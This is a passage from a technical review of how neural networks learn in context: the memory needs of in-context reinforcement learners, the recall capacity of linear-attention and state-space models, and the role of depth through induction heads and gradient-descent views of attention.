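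Language models also face a practical limit on context length. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to learn from repeated attempts at a game and tests them on unfamiliar mazes and code-breaking puzzles. The models have the same context limit of 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) regardless of size, which the paper names as a main constraint on how long they could interact with a game.

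However, longer context doesn't help on every task. *Vintix II* (2026) gave one model between 500 and 4,000 steps of example data on 46 unfamiliar tasks. More examples improved its performance in three task families, including robot-arm control and building energy control, but made little difference in the others. The paper suggests that a few examples were enough for some tasks.

That explanation doesn't apply to tasks where the agent still does badly. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, using contexts of 500 to 10,000 steps. Longer contexts helped somewhat in moderately difficult settings. In one of the hardest settings, an agent trained to imitate the progress of a learning algorithm scored −7.9 with 500 steps, −7.6 with 1,000 and −8.8 with 2,000. A second agent, trained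 to predict the best action from past experience, improved from −15.9 to −8.7 over the same range, but gained only modestly from contexts of 5,000 or 10,000 steps. Neither agent seemed able to use the longer record to learn how its partner behaved.

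## How much history an in-context reinforcement learner must keep

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a record of its earlier attempts, but not necessarily a complete one. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a Transformer needed a context of two to four attempts to learn well across attempts. In October 2026, a network that kept at most 32 recent steps and a short summary did better on long tasks than a Transformer that kept everything.

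### Predicting another agent's learning

In the method that Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced, the inner learning algorithm starts as a copy of an ordinary one. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each run's whole history, from its first random attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a Transformer to predict every action a from the history h before it and the current observation o, by minimising

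−Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

After training, they fixed the weights and let the Transformer act in new tasks, where its own observations, actions and rewards filled the context.

Dark Room, one of the test worlds, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward when it stands on the goal. After 20 steps the episode ends and the agent returns to the centre. Dark Key-to-Door has episodes of 50 steps and adds an invisible key that the agent must find before an invisible door, so there are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks.

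The context has to span several episodes because the original algorithm improves slowly. Its behaviour hardly changes within one episode, so the best prediction from a short excerpt is more of the same. A Transformer trained on such excerpts learns to copy the level of skill shown in them. Over several episodes, performance tends to improve, and to predict the later episodes the Transformer must learn how earlier rewards should change the agent's behaviour. The agent also needs earlier episodes because, at the start of an episode in Dark Room, only they can show where the goal is.

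Laskin and colleagues varied the context length and found that near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of context. The first signs of learning appeared at about one episode, probably because a context of that length still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins. They name the test environment as Dark Room in the text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the plot's caption, so two to four episodes means either 40 to 80 steps or 100 to 200.

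The facts to remember take up much less space. Seven bits can record the goal in Dark Room, and 13 bits can record the key and the door. The context must be longer because it stores raw steps, most of which are uninformative. A few episodes can still be enough because a successful agent revisits the goal in each one, which puts the goal's location back into the context. That wouldn't work for a fact the agent sees only once.

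A long context wasn't enough. Laskin and colleagues trained another Transformer with equally long contexts on the behaviour of finished experts, which contains no exploration or improvement to imitate. It failed to learn from trial and error in most of the test worlds. The number of training tasks also mattered. With 18 or fewer Dark Key-to-Door tasks, the Transformer learned nothing on new ones, and the best results came from 1,212 and 2,424 tasks. Deeper and wider Transformers did better, although every size tested learned to some extent.

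An LSTM with 512 units, trained in the same way, also learned in context on Dark Key-to-Door, though consistently less well than the Transformer. An LSTM doesn't keep a list of past steps, so the learner needs information from several episodes but not necessarily a full record of them.

### Replacing old steps with a summary

Laskin and colleagues chose worlds with short episodes so that several would fit into the context. The main limitation they stated was that most environments of interest have long episodes. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) keeps the same training method but adds a second Transformer that compresses older steps into a fixed number of vectors.

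Ma and colleagues' clearest test is a bandit task with an interruption. The player makes 50 pulls, takes random actions with no reward during a delay, and then makes 50 more pulls on the same arms. They trained three models with a 50-step delay: one with a context of 50 steps, one with a context of 300 steps, and one with a context of 50 steps plus a summary of 15 vectors. The 50-step model without a summary lost its early results during the delay and had to explore again. The other two kept them, and the summary model had the lower regret.

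At delays of 100 and 200 steps, the summary model still matched UCB, the algorithm it had learned to imitate, while the long-context model got much worse. The long context still held every pull, since even the longest game lasts 50 + 200 + 50 = 300 steps. But the long-context model used a separate learned vector to mark each position in its context, and the training games lasted only 150 steps. Training therefore never updated the vectors for the second half of the context, which is a likely cause of the failure.

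The summary model's drawback was slower training. It needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, whereas the long-context model overtook the short-context one after 25,000 to 30,000.

### One write in Recurrent Summary Memory

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) at the Australian National University built a similar memory but trained it by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their preprint, *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, describes Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), a three-layer Transformer with a width of 256 that divides the agent's experience into segments of 32 steps.

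At the start of a segment, the network loads its summary, four vectors of 256 numbers each. It then adds one record per step, containing the current observation, previous action and previous reward. To choose an action, it attends to the summary and all the records so far in the segment.

When the segment is full and another record arrives, the network rewrites the summary first. It runs four learned "write" vectors through the same three layers, where they attend to the old summary and to all 32 records. A linear map P turns the four outputs W into the new summary:

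Z_new = P(W)

The network then deletes the old summary and the 32 records, loads the new summary and starts the next segment. Any information missing from the four new vectors is lost unless the agent comes across it again. Training uses the errors in later decisions to adjust every earlier write, with no separate target for what to store.

The size of the state depends on the number of summary vectors M, the width d, the number of layers L and the segment length C. Each number takes four bytes, and two counters take 12 more:

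4 × [Md + 2L(C + 2M)d] + 12 = 4 × [1,024 + 61,440] + 12 = 249,868 bytes.

The first term in the brackets is the summary, and the second is the cache of keys and values for 40 slots (32 records, four summary vectors and four write vectors) in each of three layers. A Transformer of the same size that keeps its full history stores 2 × 3 × 256 × 4 = 6,144 bytes per step. Its cache exceeds RSM's total after 41 steps and reaches 24.58 million bytes after 4,000.

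Only the summary is kept from one segment to the next, and it takes up 4,096 bytes, less than 2 per cent of the state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) network in the same experiments carries 3,072 bytes. RSM and the GRU network therefore have about the same amount of long-term memory, but RSM also has exact access to its recent steps.

### Results at 500 and 4,000 steps

Jiawen Wang and colleagues used four tasks. In their version of Dark Key-to-Door, the agent makes repeated attempts in an 8 × 8 room within 500 steps. In CountRecall, the agent sees a sequence of 104 cards from four categories and must answer at each step how many cards of a given category have appeared. MazeRunner is a hidden 15 × 15 maze with three goals and scrambled controls. In the T-Maze, a cue at the first step shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor.

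They compared RSM with the full-history Transformer, a GRU, a sliding window and Memo (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025). The sliding window lets each layer attend to the last 40 steps, so its state is almost the same size as RSM's. Like RSM, Memo summarises each segment, but it keeps all the summaries, so its state grows.

All the networks trained for 8 million steps on tasks of at most 500 steps. They then continued with fixed weights for 4,000 steps in the same room or maze. CountRecall and the T-Maze have a fixed length, so they were not tested on longer runs. The CountRecall and T-Maze columns give the fractions of correct answers and successful runs, respectively.

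| Memory | State after 4,000 steps | Key-to-Door: doors in first 500 steps | Key-to-Door: doors in last 500 of 4,000 | MazeRunner: share of goals, 500 steps | MazeRunner: goals in last 500 of 4,000 | CountRecall | T-Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 0.804 | 26.6 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.737 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 0.643 | 19.1 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
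| Memo | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.863 | 1.8 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Sliding window | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 0.750 | 2.6 | – | – |
| RSM without summary | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.738 | 19.2 | 0.680 | 0.514 |

At the training horizon, the large memories have no clear advantage, even though state sizes differ by a factor of up to about a thousand. The full-history Transformer is slightly more accurate on CountRecall, and Memo reaches more goals in MazeRunner, but both differences are smaller than the margins the researchers had set as meaningful.

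So little memory is enough because, as in the bandits, a few numbers summarise everything that matters in these tasks. The T-Maze cue is one bit, the positions of the key and door in an 8 × 8 room take 12 bits, and four running totals of at most 104 cards take under 27 bits. The summary's 1,024 numbers have ample room for this information.

Over 4,000 steps, the differences become large. RSM's rate on Key-to-Door rises from 29.1 to 46.0 because the last 500 steps no longer include the search for the key and door. The full-history Transformer stays at about 28, and in MazeRunner it almost stops reaching goals. RSM finished ahead of all the other memories in all three training runs, but its lead over the GRU on Key-to-Door varied from 1.6 to 7.7 doors, so three runs give only a rough estimate of that lead.

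The comparison with the sliding window over 4,000 steps isn't quite fair. The sliding window numbers steps from the start of the task, so after step 500 it uses position numbers that never occurred in training. The comparison at 500 steps doesn't have this problem, and RSM opened five more doors than the sliding window with the same amount of state. In MazeRunner at 500 steps, the two didn't differ consistently.

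### What the agent does with its summary

Jiawen Wang and colleagues tested whether trained networks used the summary they carried by clearing it at every boundary. This eliminated the summary's benefit on all four tasks. On CountRecall, the cleared network did worse than one trained without a summary, because it had never learned to work from recent steps alone.

They also replaced one task's summary with another's. On Key-to-Door, the agent became much more likely on its next attempt to go where the key had been in the other task. On CountRecall, the agent gave totals that matched the other task's cards until the next rewrite of the summary. In a third test, they left the summary in place but blocked attention to it, which reduced Key-to-Door performance to about the level of the network without a summary. Blocking attention to the earlier steps of the current segment reduced performance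 about as much, so the agent relied on both parts of its memory.

A larger summary made no consistent difference on Key-to-Door. Networks with 1, 4, 8 and 16 summary vectors opened 45.3, 46.0, 45.3 and 45.9 doors in the last 500 steps. The one-vector network carries 1,024 bytes between segments, a third of what the GRU carries, but averaged more doors than the GRU's 40.6. Ma and colleagues likewise found that a small summary was enough in Dark Room.

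Changing how the network writes had a much bigger effect than changing how much it can store. In one version, Jiawen Wang and colleagues stopped later errors from adjusting earlier writes. The state stayed the same size, but accuracy on CountRecall fell from 0.989 to 0.914, still far above the 0.680 of the network without a summary.

In another version, the network added each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it:

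Z_new = Z_old + P(W)

Adding each new summary to the old one, instead of replacing it, worked about as well as RSM at 500 steps, and also over 4,000 steps on Key-to-Door. In MazeRunner, however, its score fell from 20.8 goals in the first 500 steps to 5.0 in the last 500. The same network still reached 21.2 goals at the end when the researchers wiped its memory after each attempt, so the carried-over memory caused the drop. Replacement keeps the length of each summary vector below a fixed limit because P always receives normalised outputs, but with addition the limit rises with every write. The added summaries drifted steadily in one direction and grew to tens of times the size of RSM's. A 500-step task has only 15 rewrites, too few to reveal the problem, while a 4,000-step run has about 125.

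Replacement may not be the best rule. In Dark Room, Ma and colleagues got higher and more consistent rewards with a gate that keeps an adjustable fraction of each old value than with replacement. Jiawen Wang and colleagues didn't try a gate.

### Evidence that has gone out of date

Keeping old evidence can also hurt performance. In another test, the Key-to-Door layout changed every 500 steps without any signal, and the agent kept its memory. RSM opened an average of 9.4 doors per new layout, while no other memory averaged more than 1.9. But RSM found the door in only 34 per cent of the new layouts, probably because its memory of the old layout misdirected its search. The network without a summary found the door in 72 per cent, though it couldn't remember the way back.

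*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that rely on attention or a cache. They struggled when a task required them to replace what they had stored, while LSTM-based agents, which can learn to forget, did well. *ALER* (2026) describes an agent that handles retention and replacement separately, with slots that preserve a cue and independent writes that can change it. The agent succeeded every time in corridors three times as long as those it had trained on.

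### Why more state can do worse

The counting bound gives the smallest state that could work, but extra state can make performance worse. Jiawen Wang and colleagues ran Memo on one MazeRunner maze for 4,000 steps, once with its memory intact and once with the memory wiped after every attempt. In the last 500 steps, Memo reached 1.8 goals with its memory intact and 22.2 with it wiped. The weights were the same, so the accumulated summaries must have lowered performance. MazeRunner training tasks contain only one attempt, so Memo had never learned how to handle summaries from earlier attempts.

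The full-history Transformer declined from 3.6 goals to 0.7 even when the researchers wiped its memory after every attempt, so old records can't be the only cause. The researchers don't identify another cause.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests of Memo on a more realistic task. A simulated robot had to find a series of objects in an unfamiliar house containing about 30 objects. Training runs lasted 4,096 steps and test runs lasted 32,000. Memo and a full-history Transformer both improved for about 10,000 steps and then got worse. Memo no longer declined when it kept only its 1,024 most recent cache entries from step 6,000 on. It also did worse with summaries of 64 vectors per segment than with summaries of 32 or 16.

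After further training on runs of 16,384 steps, the full-history Transformer improved considerably, recovering part of its lost performance, and maintained this level on runs up to at least twice as long. A network therefore has to learn to use a large state at the run lengths it will encounter, but the large state isn't harmful in itself. This agrees with the AdA results, where a longer memory helped only after training with more trials.

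These results don't show that a small summary is always enough. In the house, Gupta and colleagues also tested a fixed-size summary of 32 or 64 vectors, and its success rate was about 5 per cent lower than Memo's. A house with 30 objects holds more to remember than a room with one key and one door, so the fixed summary may have run out of space. But Gupta and colleagues think the main problem was training. The training signal from a late decision must pass back through every rewrite in between to reach an early one, whereas Memo's later decisions can use each old summary directly. When they enlarged the fixed summary to 128 vectors, training became unstable. RSM also trained slowly, taking at least 4.4 million steps to reach a standard on Key-to-Door that the other successful memories reached within 3.6 million.

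## Fixed-size memory in recurrent and linear-attention models

Four vectors were enough for Key-to-Door because the agent had only two positions to remember. A list of unrelated facts can't be condensed like that, so researchers use such lists to measure how much a fixed-size state can hold. The usual test is associative recall. A model reads key-value pairs, such as A 6, B 3, C 7, then sees one of the keys again and has to give its value. If the key is B, the answer is 3. The pairs change with every sequence, so the weights can't store them. In a harder version, the model has to answer many queries, so it must keep all the pairs.

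For models trained specifically for this test, the number of pairs they retrieve depends mainly on state size. On other tasks, models with the same state size can perform very differently.

### Writing pairs into a matrix

Linear attention writes a pair into its matrix S by adding the outer product of the key k and the value v, which is every number in k multiplied by every number in v:

S_new = S_old + k vᵀ

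A query q then returns

Sᵀq = Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ

If all keys have length one, q · k is 1 for a key identical to the query, and any other key adds its value in proportion to its overlap with the query.

Suppose key A is (1, 0) and its value is red, which the model represents as (1, 0). Key B is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is blue, represented as (0, 1). After the model writes both pairs to the matrix, its rows are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). A query for A returns (1, 0.6), in which red is still the larger component, but some blue is mixed in because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6.

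Suppose we add key C, which is (0.8, 0.6) and is also paired with blue. It overlaps with A by 0.8, so a query for A now returns (1, 1.4), and the model wrongly answers blue. The pair A-red is still in the matrix, but the two blue pairs together outweigh it. Real keys have dozens of numbers and overlap less, but interference still builds up as the matrix fills.

The delta rule reduces interference by checking what the matrix already returns for the new key and writing only the difference:

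S_new = S_old + β k (v − S_oldᵀk)ᵀ

With β = 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. If A changes from red to blue, the matrix returns (1, 1) for A under plain addition, which is a tie between red and blue, and (0, 1) under the delta rule. The benefit is less clear when two different keys overlap, as A and B do.

| Query | Correct value | Plain addition | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key A, written first | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
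| Key B, written last | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |

The delta rule stores the newest pair exactly but weakens the older one, for which red is now barely ahead. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found the same bias toward recent items in trained models. When copying a string of random tokens, models using the delta rule were 1.41 times as accurate on the last 16 tokens as on the first 16. Models using plain linear attention were slightly less accurate on the last 16.

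Many designs also have a forget gate, which multiplies the old matrix by a number α before each write. With α at 0.99, a pair keeps about 37 per cent of its strength after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000. The gate helps clear out old information, but the model must learn to keep α extremely close to 1 to retain anything for thousands of steps.

### How many pairs fit

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly interference grows in a simplified, single-layer Mamba, whose memory is also a matrix built from outer products. Each stored pair adds a small error to every lookup. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel. With F pairs stored in an N × D matrix, the total error is typically about √(F/(ND)), compared with 1 for the correct value.

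The correct symbol must also score higher than all the others in the vocabulary. Among V symbols, the largest error is about √(2 ln V) times the typical one. The probability of a correct answer is then roughly

Φ( √(ND/F) − √(2 ln V) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. This probability reaches one half when ND = 2F ln V. For 1,000 facts and 1,024 symbols, that is about 13,900 numbers. Doubling the facts doubles it to about 27,700, but doubling the vocabulary raises it only to about 15,200. The state therefore has to grow linearly with the number of facts and logarithmically with the vocabulary.

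The simplified models that Koren and colleagues trained followed this curve closely, as did the full Mamba after they adjusted one constant. They reported the best of several training runs for each setting because they were testing whether a model could hold the pairs, not how often training would succeed. They also proved that this growth is unavoidable for any fixed-state model, using an argument similar to the counting bound.

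Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the constant for linear attention. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, half keys and half values, and states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. Both plain linear attention and the delta rule retrieved about S/32 pairs from a state of S numbers, or about 8, 32 and 128 pairs. With 32,768 symbols, the figure was S/36. This is close to the S/37 expected if the divisor grows in proportion to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, since ln 32,768 is 15/13 of ln 8,192.

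They then kept the state size fixed and varied the rest of a plain linear-attention model, using 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters, widths from 32 to 512, and 1 to 16 heads. Most versions still retrieved about S/32 pairs. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with few heads and very unequal key and value sizes.

In the 2022 comparison by state size, models with more state also did more computation, so either could have explained their better results. Widening a linear-attention model without enlarging its state adds arithmetic at each step, but it hardly improved recall. Computation is therefore unlikely to explain why a larger state helps, at least for storing arbitrary pairs.

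The S/36 rule also held up fairly well at a much larger scale. One layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models has a state of about 130,000 numbers, judging from their figures, so the rule predicts that it could hold about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of this size on contexts of about 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. The delta rule retrieved 3,442 pairs, about 4 per cent below the prediction, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018, about 16 per cent below.

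A fixed-size state can therefore hold a lot, although these models use the space inefficiently. Recording one of 4,096 possible values takes 12 bits, but 32 numbers at 32-bit precision take up 1,024 bits. The efficiency is a little over 1 per cent, or somewhat more if we count the information needed to identify the key.

### Enlarging the state of a trained model

If state size limits recall, enlarging the state of an existing model should help. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *StateX* on two public language models with about 1.3 billion parameters each, one using gated linear attention and the other Mamba2, a later version of Mamba.

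The gated linear attention model has four heads in each layer, each with its own matrix. Shen and colleagues merged them into one head with keys and values four times as long, so the new matrix has 16 times as many entries as each old one, or four times as many as all four combined. The number of parameters stays the same because the layer still computes the same number of key and value entries. Mamba2's heads don't have separate keys to merge, so they lengthened the model's keys from 128 to 512 numbers, which added less than 1 per cent to the parameters.

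They enlarged four layers in each model, trained it on another 10 billion tokens, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training but kept its original state size. The table gives total state size in millions of numbers and accuracy in per cent.

| | Gated linear attention, original state | Gated linear attention, enlarged | Mamba2, original state | Mamba2, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
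| Total state | 12.6 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 37.4 |
| Questions about documents | 43.7 | 45.1 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| In-context learning, 24 examples | 48.4 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 26.0 | 42.2 | 33.2 | 39.2 |

The gains from a larger state were small on document questions, perhaps because the documents had at most 2,000 tokens. The gains were largest on the tests with hidden facts, which used texts of up to 64,000 tokens. This is where a larger state should help most, because the model also writes all the irrelevant text to the matrix, where it interferes with the fact.

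Enlarging every layer made the models much worse. The method resets some of the weights in each enlarged layer, and the extra training was too short for the models to recover from so many resets. The modest gains in the table may therefore underestimate how much a model could benefit from having a larger state from the start.

Shen and colleagues also trained gated linear attention models of 340 million parameters from scratch, with different numbers of heads. Going from 16 heads to one makes the state 16 times as large without changing the number of parameters. The average recall score rose from 15.4 with 16 heads to 21.8 with eight, 24.0 with four and 26.0 with one. The larger state most likely caused the improvement, since Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the number of heads had little effect when the state stayed the same size.

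### Different recall from the same amount of state

In a small test by Zhou, three models that each had a state of 2,048 numbers differed widely in how many pairs they could recall with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The sequences had 32 symbols and room for at most ten pairs. Gated linear attention recalled nine pairs, plain linear attention three, and Mamba one. A Mamba with four times as much state still recalled only one pair, while a Transformer recalled all ten.

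The S/32 rule suggests that a state of 2,048 numbers could hold about 64 pairs, so none of these models should have run out of space. The ranking also differs from Lindqvist and Orvieto's, in which plain linear attention and the delta rule did best and models with forget gates learned more slowly but gradually caught up. The scores in Zhou's test probably reflect how well each small model had learned the task rather than how much its state could hold.

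Mamba's score is an especially doubtful measure of capacity. Zhou notes that Mamba normally needs longer training on this task, and gave it extra information about position to help. Koren and colleagues found that Mamba's recall also depends on a short convolution, which combines each symbol with the one before it. The model needs this to write a key and its value into the matrix together, because the key arrives one step earlier. A simplified Mamba had almost perfect recall with the convolution but failed completely without it, and a larger state would not have fixed this.

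Design can matter in larger models too. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with equally large states to copy 4,096 random tokens.

| Design | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 3,743 |
| Delta rule | 3,701 |
| Delta rule with a forget gate | 3,605 |
| Forget gate, one rate for each head | 3,428 |
| Forget gate, separate rates within a head | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention (delta rule, separate rates within a head) | 1,988 |

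The two designs at the bottom of the table can forget at a different rate in each part of the matrix. In many parts, training never brought α close enough to 1, so the layer kept erasing what it had stored. In smaller models, all the designs were within about 6 per cent of plain linear attention. The gap therefore grew with the length of the string, as we would expect if gradual forgetting caused it.

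The training method also affects how much of its state a model uses. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes a way to train a recurrent network without passing the error signal back through every step, since the signal often fades along the way. A Transformer first learns to compress the past into a fixed-size memory that helps predict the future. The recurrent network then learns to turn each of these memories into the next one, and afterward gets some fine-tuning on its own memories.

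With the same network and state, this method did better than ordinary training in every setting across five artificial tasks, including copying, associative recall and learning modular arithmetic from examples. But it still didn't solve associative recall, so the fading signal can't be the only obstacle on that task.

### Capacity that language models don't use

Language models with a fixed-size state are known for poor recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested whether the size of the state is the cause by training language models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. Four used different kinds of linear attention, and one was an ordinary Transformer.

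The models predicted most tokens about equally well. The Transformer did better when a rare two-token phrase reappeared and a model could predict its second token by looking up the earlier use. Its advantage was largest when the earlier use was more than 500 tokens back. But such phrases accounted for only 1.7 per cent of tokens, so ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to improve recall.

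A copying test showed that the fixed-state models had left capacity unused. Each model read a passage of 2,048 tokens and then predicted the same passage again, one token at a time. The Transformer got 95.4 per cent of the tokens right, but the delta-rule model got only 56 per cent. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model got roughly 50 per cent right, about the same as if it had never seen the passage. That baseline is high because much of ordinary text is predictable. After further training on copying, the model got 99.8 per cent right at that length with a state of the same size.

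This training reduced the model's accuracy at predicting new text from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent. A milder approach avoided most of that loss. During the last fifth of ordinary training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context. Averaged over the four kinds of linear attention, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points, while general prediction became slightly worse.

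One Kimi Delta Attention model trained this way from the beginning reached 48.9 per cent on fact extraction, compared with 52.1 per cent for the Transformer with ordinary training. At this size and context length, most of the Transformer's advantage on these tests came from how the models had learned to use their state. But the same changes also improved the Transformer, so the fixed-state models did not catch up with a Transformer given as much recall training.

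### From recall to learning

A model that repeats a stored value has improved by reading its context, but only on questions whose answers it has already seen. Most learning also requires answering new questions. In linear attention, the overlap between keys that causes recall errors can help the model do this. If the model in the numerical example had seen only A and B, a query for C would return (0.8, 0.96), or blue, because C is closer to B than to A. This would be a sensible guess in a classification task, though meaningless in a recall test.

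Learning can also require less storage than recall, as with the running totals that are enough for linear regression.

In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) compared thirteen architectures: three older recurrent networks, two convolutional networks (which combine inputs within a fixed window), two Transformers, and six newer alternatives such as Mamba and RetNet (a linear-attention design whose memory fades at a fixed rate). They trained the models on sequences of 32 examples in associative recall, linear regression and the classification of points into clusters.

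All thirteen models could learn in context on the easiest versions of the tasks. On the hardest version of linear regression, Mamba and RetNet matched the Transformers and ridge regression, a standard statistical method, after 31 examples. On the hardest classification task, Mamba had the highest accuracy after 255 examples. The LSTM sometimes came close to the newer designs, but only with a few training settings.

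These results show that a fixed-state model can match a Transformer at learning from a few dozen examples. They don't separate the effect of state size from that of design, because Lee and colleagues didn't match the models on state size. Lee and colleagues did give the smaller architectures extra runs with about 500,000 parameters, so that a shortage of weights wouldn't put them at a disadvantage.

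Models that could learn in context didn't always do so. Lee and colleagues also tested models on image-labelling tasks like those of Chan and colleagues, which a network could solve either by memorising the labels or by using the examples in the context. RetNet, among the best models on the earlier tasks, learned to use the context in only 2 of 108 runs. All three recurrent networks also tended to memorise, but in their best runs they learned in context, which contradicts Chan and colleagues' finding that such networks couldn't do so on this kind of task.

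*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed the gap between recall and learning most clearly, using invented languages. Each language comes from a random diagram of 4 to 12 points joined by arrows, with a symbol on each arrow. Following the arrows produces a string of their symbols. A model reads 10 to 20 strings from an unfamiliar language, about 380 symbols in all, and must predict which symbols can come next.

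Transformers did much better than the other architectures at every amount of training data. Most of the others did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a lot of training. The architectures differed much less on associative recall with sequences of similar length, but that test was easy because it used only 40 symbols and so could contain at most 40 different pairs.

A lack of raw memory can't explain the gap on the languages. By a rough count, even the largest diagram takes about 400 bits to describe, and 51 numbers at 32-bit precision could record all the strings. It is harder to rule out a lack of usable memory, because a linear-attention model stores pairs inefficiently and might need several thousand numbers to record what followed each combination of symbols.

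But the models also differed in the operations they had learned. Akyürek and colleagues found that Transformers search the context for earlier occurrences of the last one or two symbols and base their predictions on what followed. They built this search into other models as a set of fixed attention heads. With 2,500 training examples, gated linear attention's share of valid predictions rose from 52.6 to 94.6 per cent, slightly above the ordinary Transformer's 92.6.

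The new heads also gave the model access to a record of earlier input, so they added state as well as a better way to search. A test on ordinary text comes closer to separating the effects of state and search. Two copies of a gated linear attention language model received the same number of new heads. In one copy, every head matched only the last symbol, while in the other, different heads matched the last one, two or three symbols. The single-symbol heads reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.65 to 15.54, and the mixture reduced it to 15.24. Both copies could consult the earlier text, so most of the gain came from how they searched it.

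State size therefore predicts well how many unrelated items a linear-attention model can hold once it has learned to store and find them. It explains much less about which architectures learn best in context, because many of the models compared stored much less than their state could hold. Kirsch and colleagues may have found such a close link between state size and learning partly because their tasks rewarded storing many examples and comparing new images with them.

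## Where depth and parameter count do matter

A model can hold everything it needs in its state and still lack the operations to learn from it. A Transformer computes layer by layer, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Experiments on small Transformers show this limit fairly clearly. Larger language models also do better at some kinds of in-context learning, but they usually have more state as well as more parameters, and few experiments separate the effects of the two.

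### Induction heads

The Transformers that learned invented languages searched the context for earlier occurrences of the latest symbols and predicted what had followed them. The simplest mechanism of this kind is the induction head. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

An induction head needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and each word is one token. The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the second head searches for positions that record "Ada" as the previous token, finds "Lovelace", and copies it into the prediction.

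A model with one attention layer can't look up which token followed an earlier "Ada". It computes the key for "Lovelace" from that token alone, so the key doesn't encode the "Ada" before it. A query for "Ada" can find the earlier "Ada", but the vector stored there doesn't encode the token that came next.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 Transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this gain rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in cross-entropy after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A gain of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never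 formed them and never learned much from context.

A two-layer model has more parameters and a larger cache than a one-layer model of the same width, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the extra processing step mattered. A second experiment comes closer. Olsson and colleagues changed each head's keys so that the key at position j became a mixture of two neighbours:

k′ⱼ = a kⱼ + (1 − a) kⱼ₋₁

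Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If a is small, the key for "Lovelace" comes mostly from "Ada", and a single layer can find it. One-layer models with this change did learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. The change adds one parameter per head and no vectors to the cache, so neither parameter count nor state size explains the improvement. Mamba's short convolution similarly joins a key to the value that follows it.

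Removing induction heads from small, trained attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues' evidence is mainly correlational. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may form at the same time as induction heads, since any mechanism that combines layers could become possible at that point.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

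An induction head repeats something from the context. To answer a new question, a model must extract a rule from its examples, and depth limits this too. The clearest case is linear regression, where a learner must find the weights W that turn each input xᵢ into its output yᵢ. Gradient descent improves W by repeatedly reducing the average squared error over N examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

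With step size η, one step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

This is the formula for linear attention, multiplied by η/N, with the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this correspondence to construct weights that make a single linear attention layer carry out exactly one step of gradient descent.

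Further layers can carry out further steps, although no layer stores W explicitly. Each layer subtracts from every output the part that its step has explained:

yᵢ ← yᵢ − ΔW xᵢ

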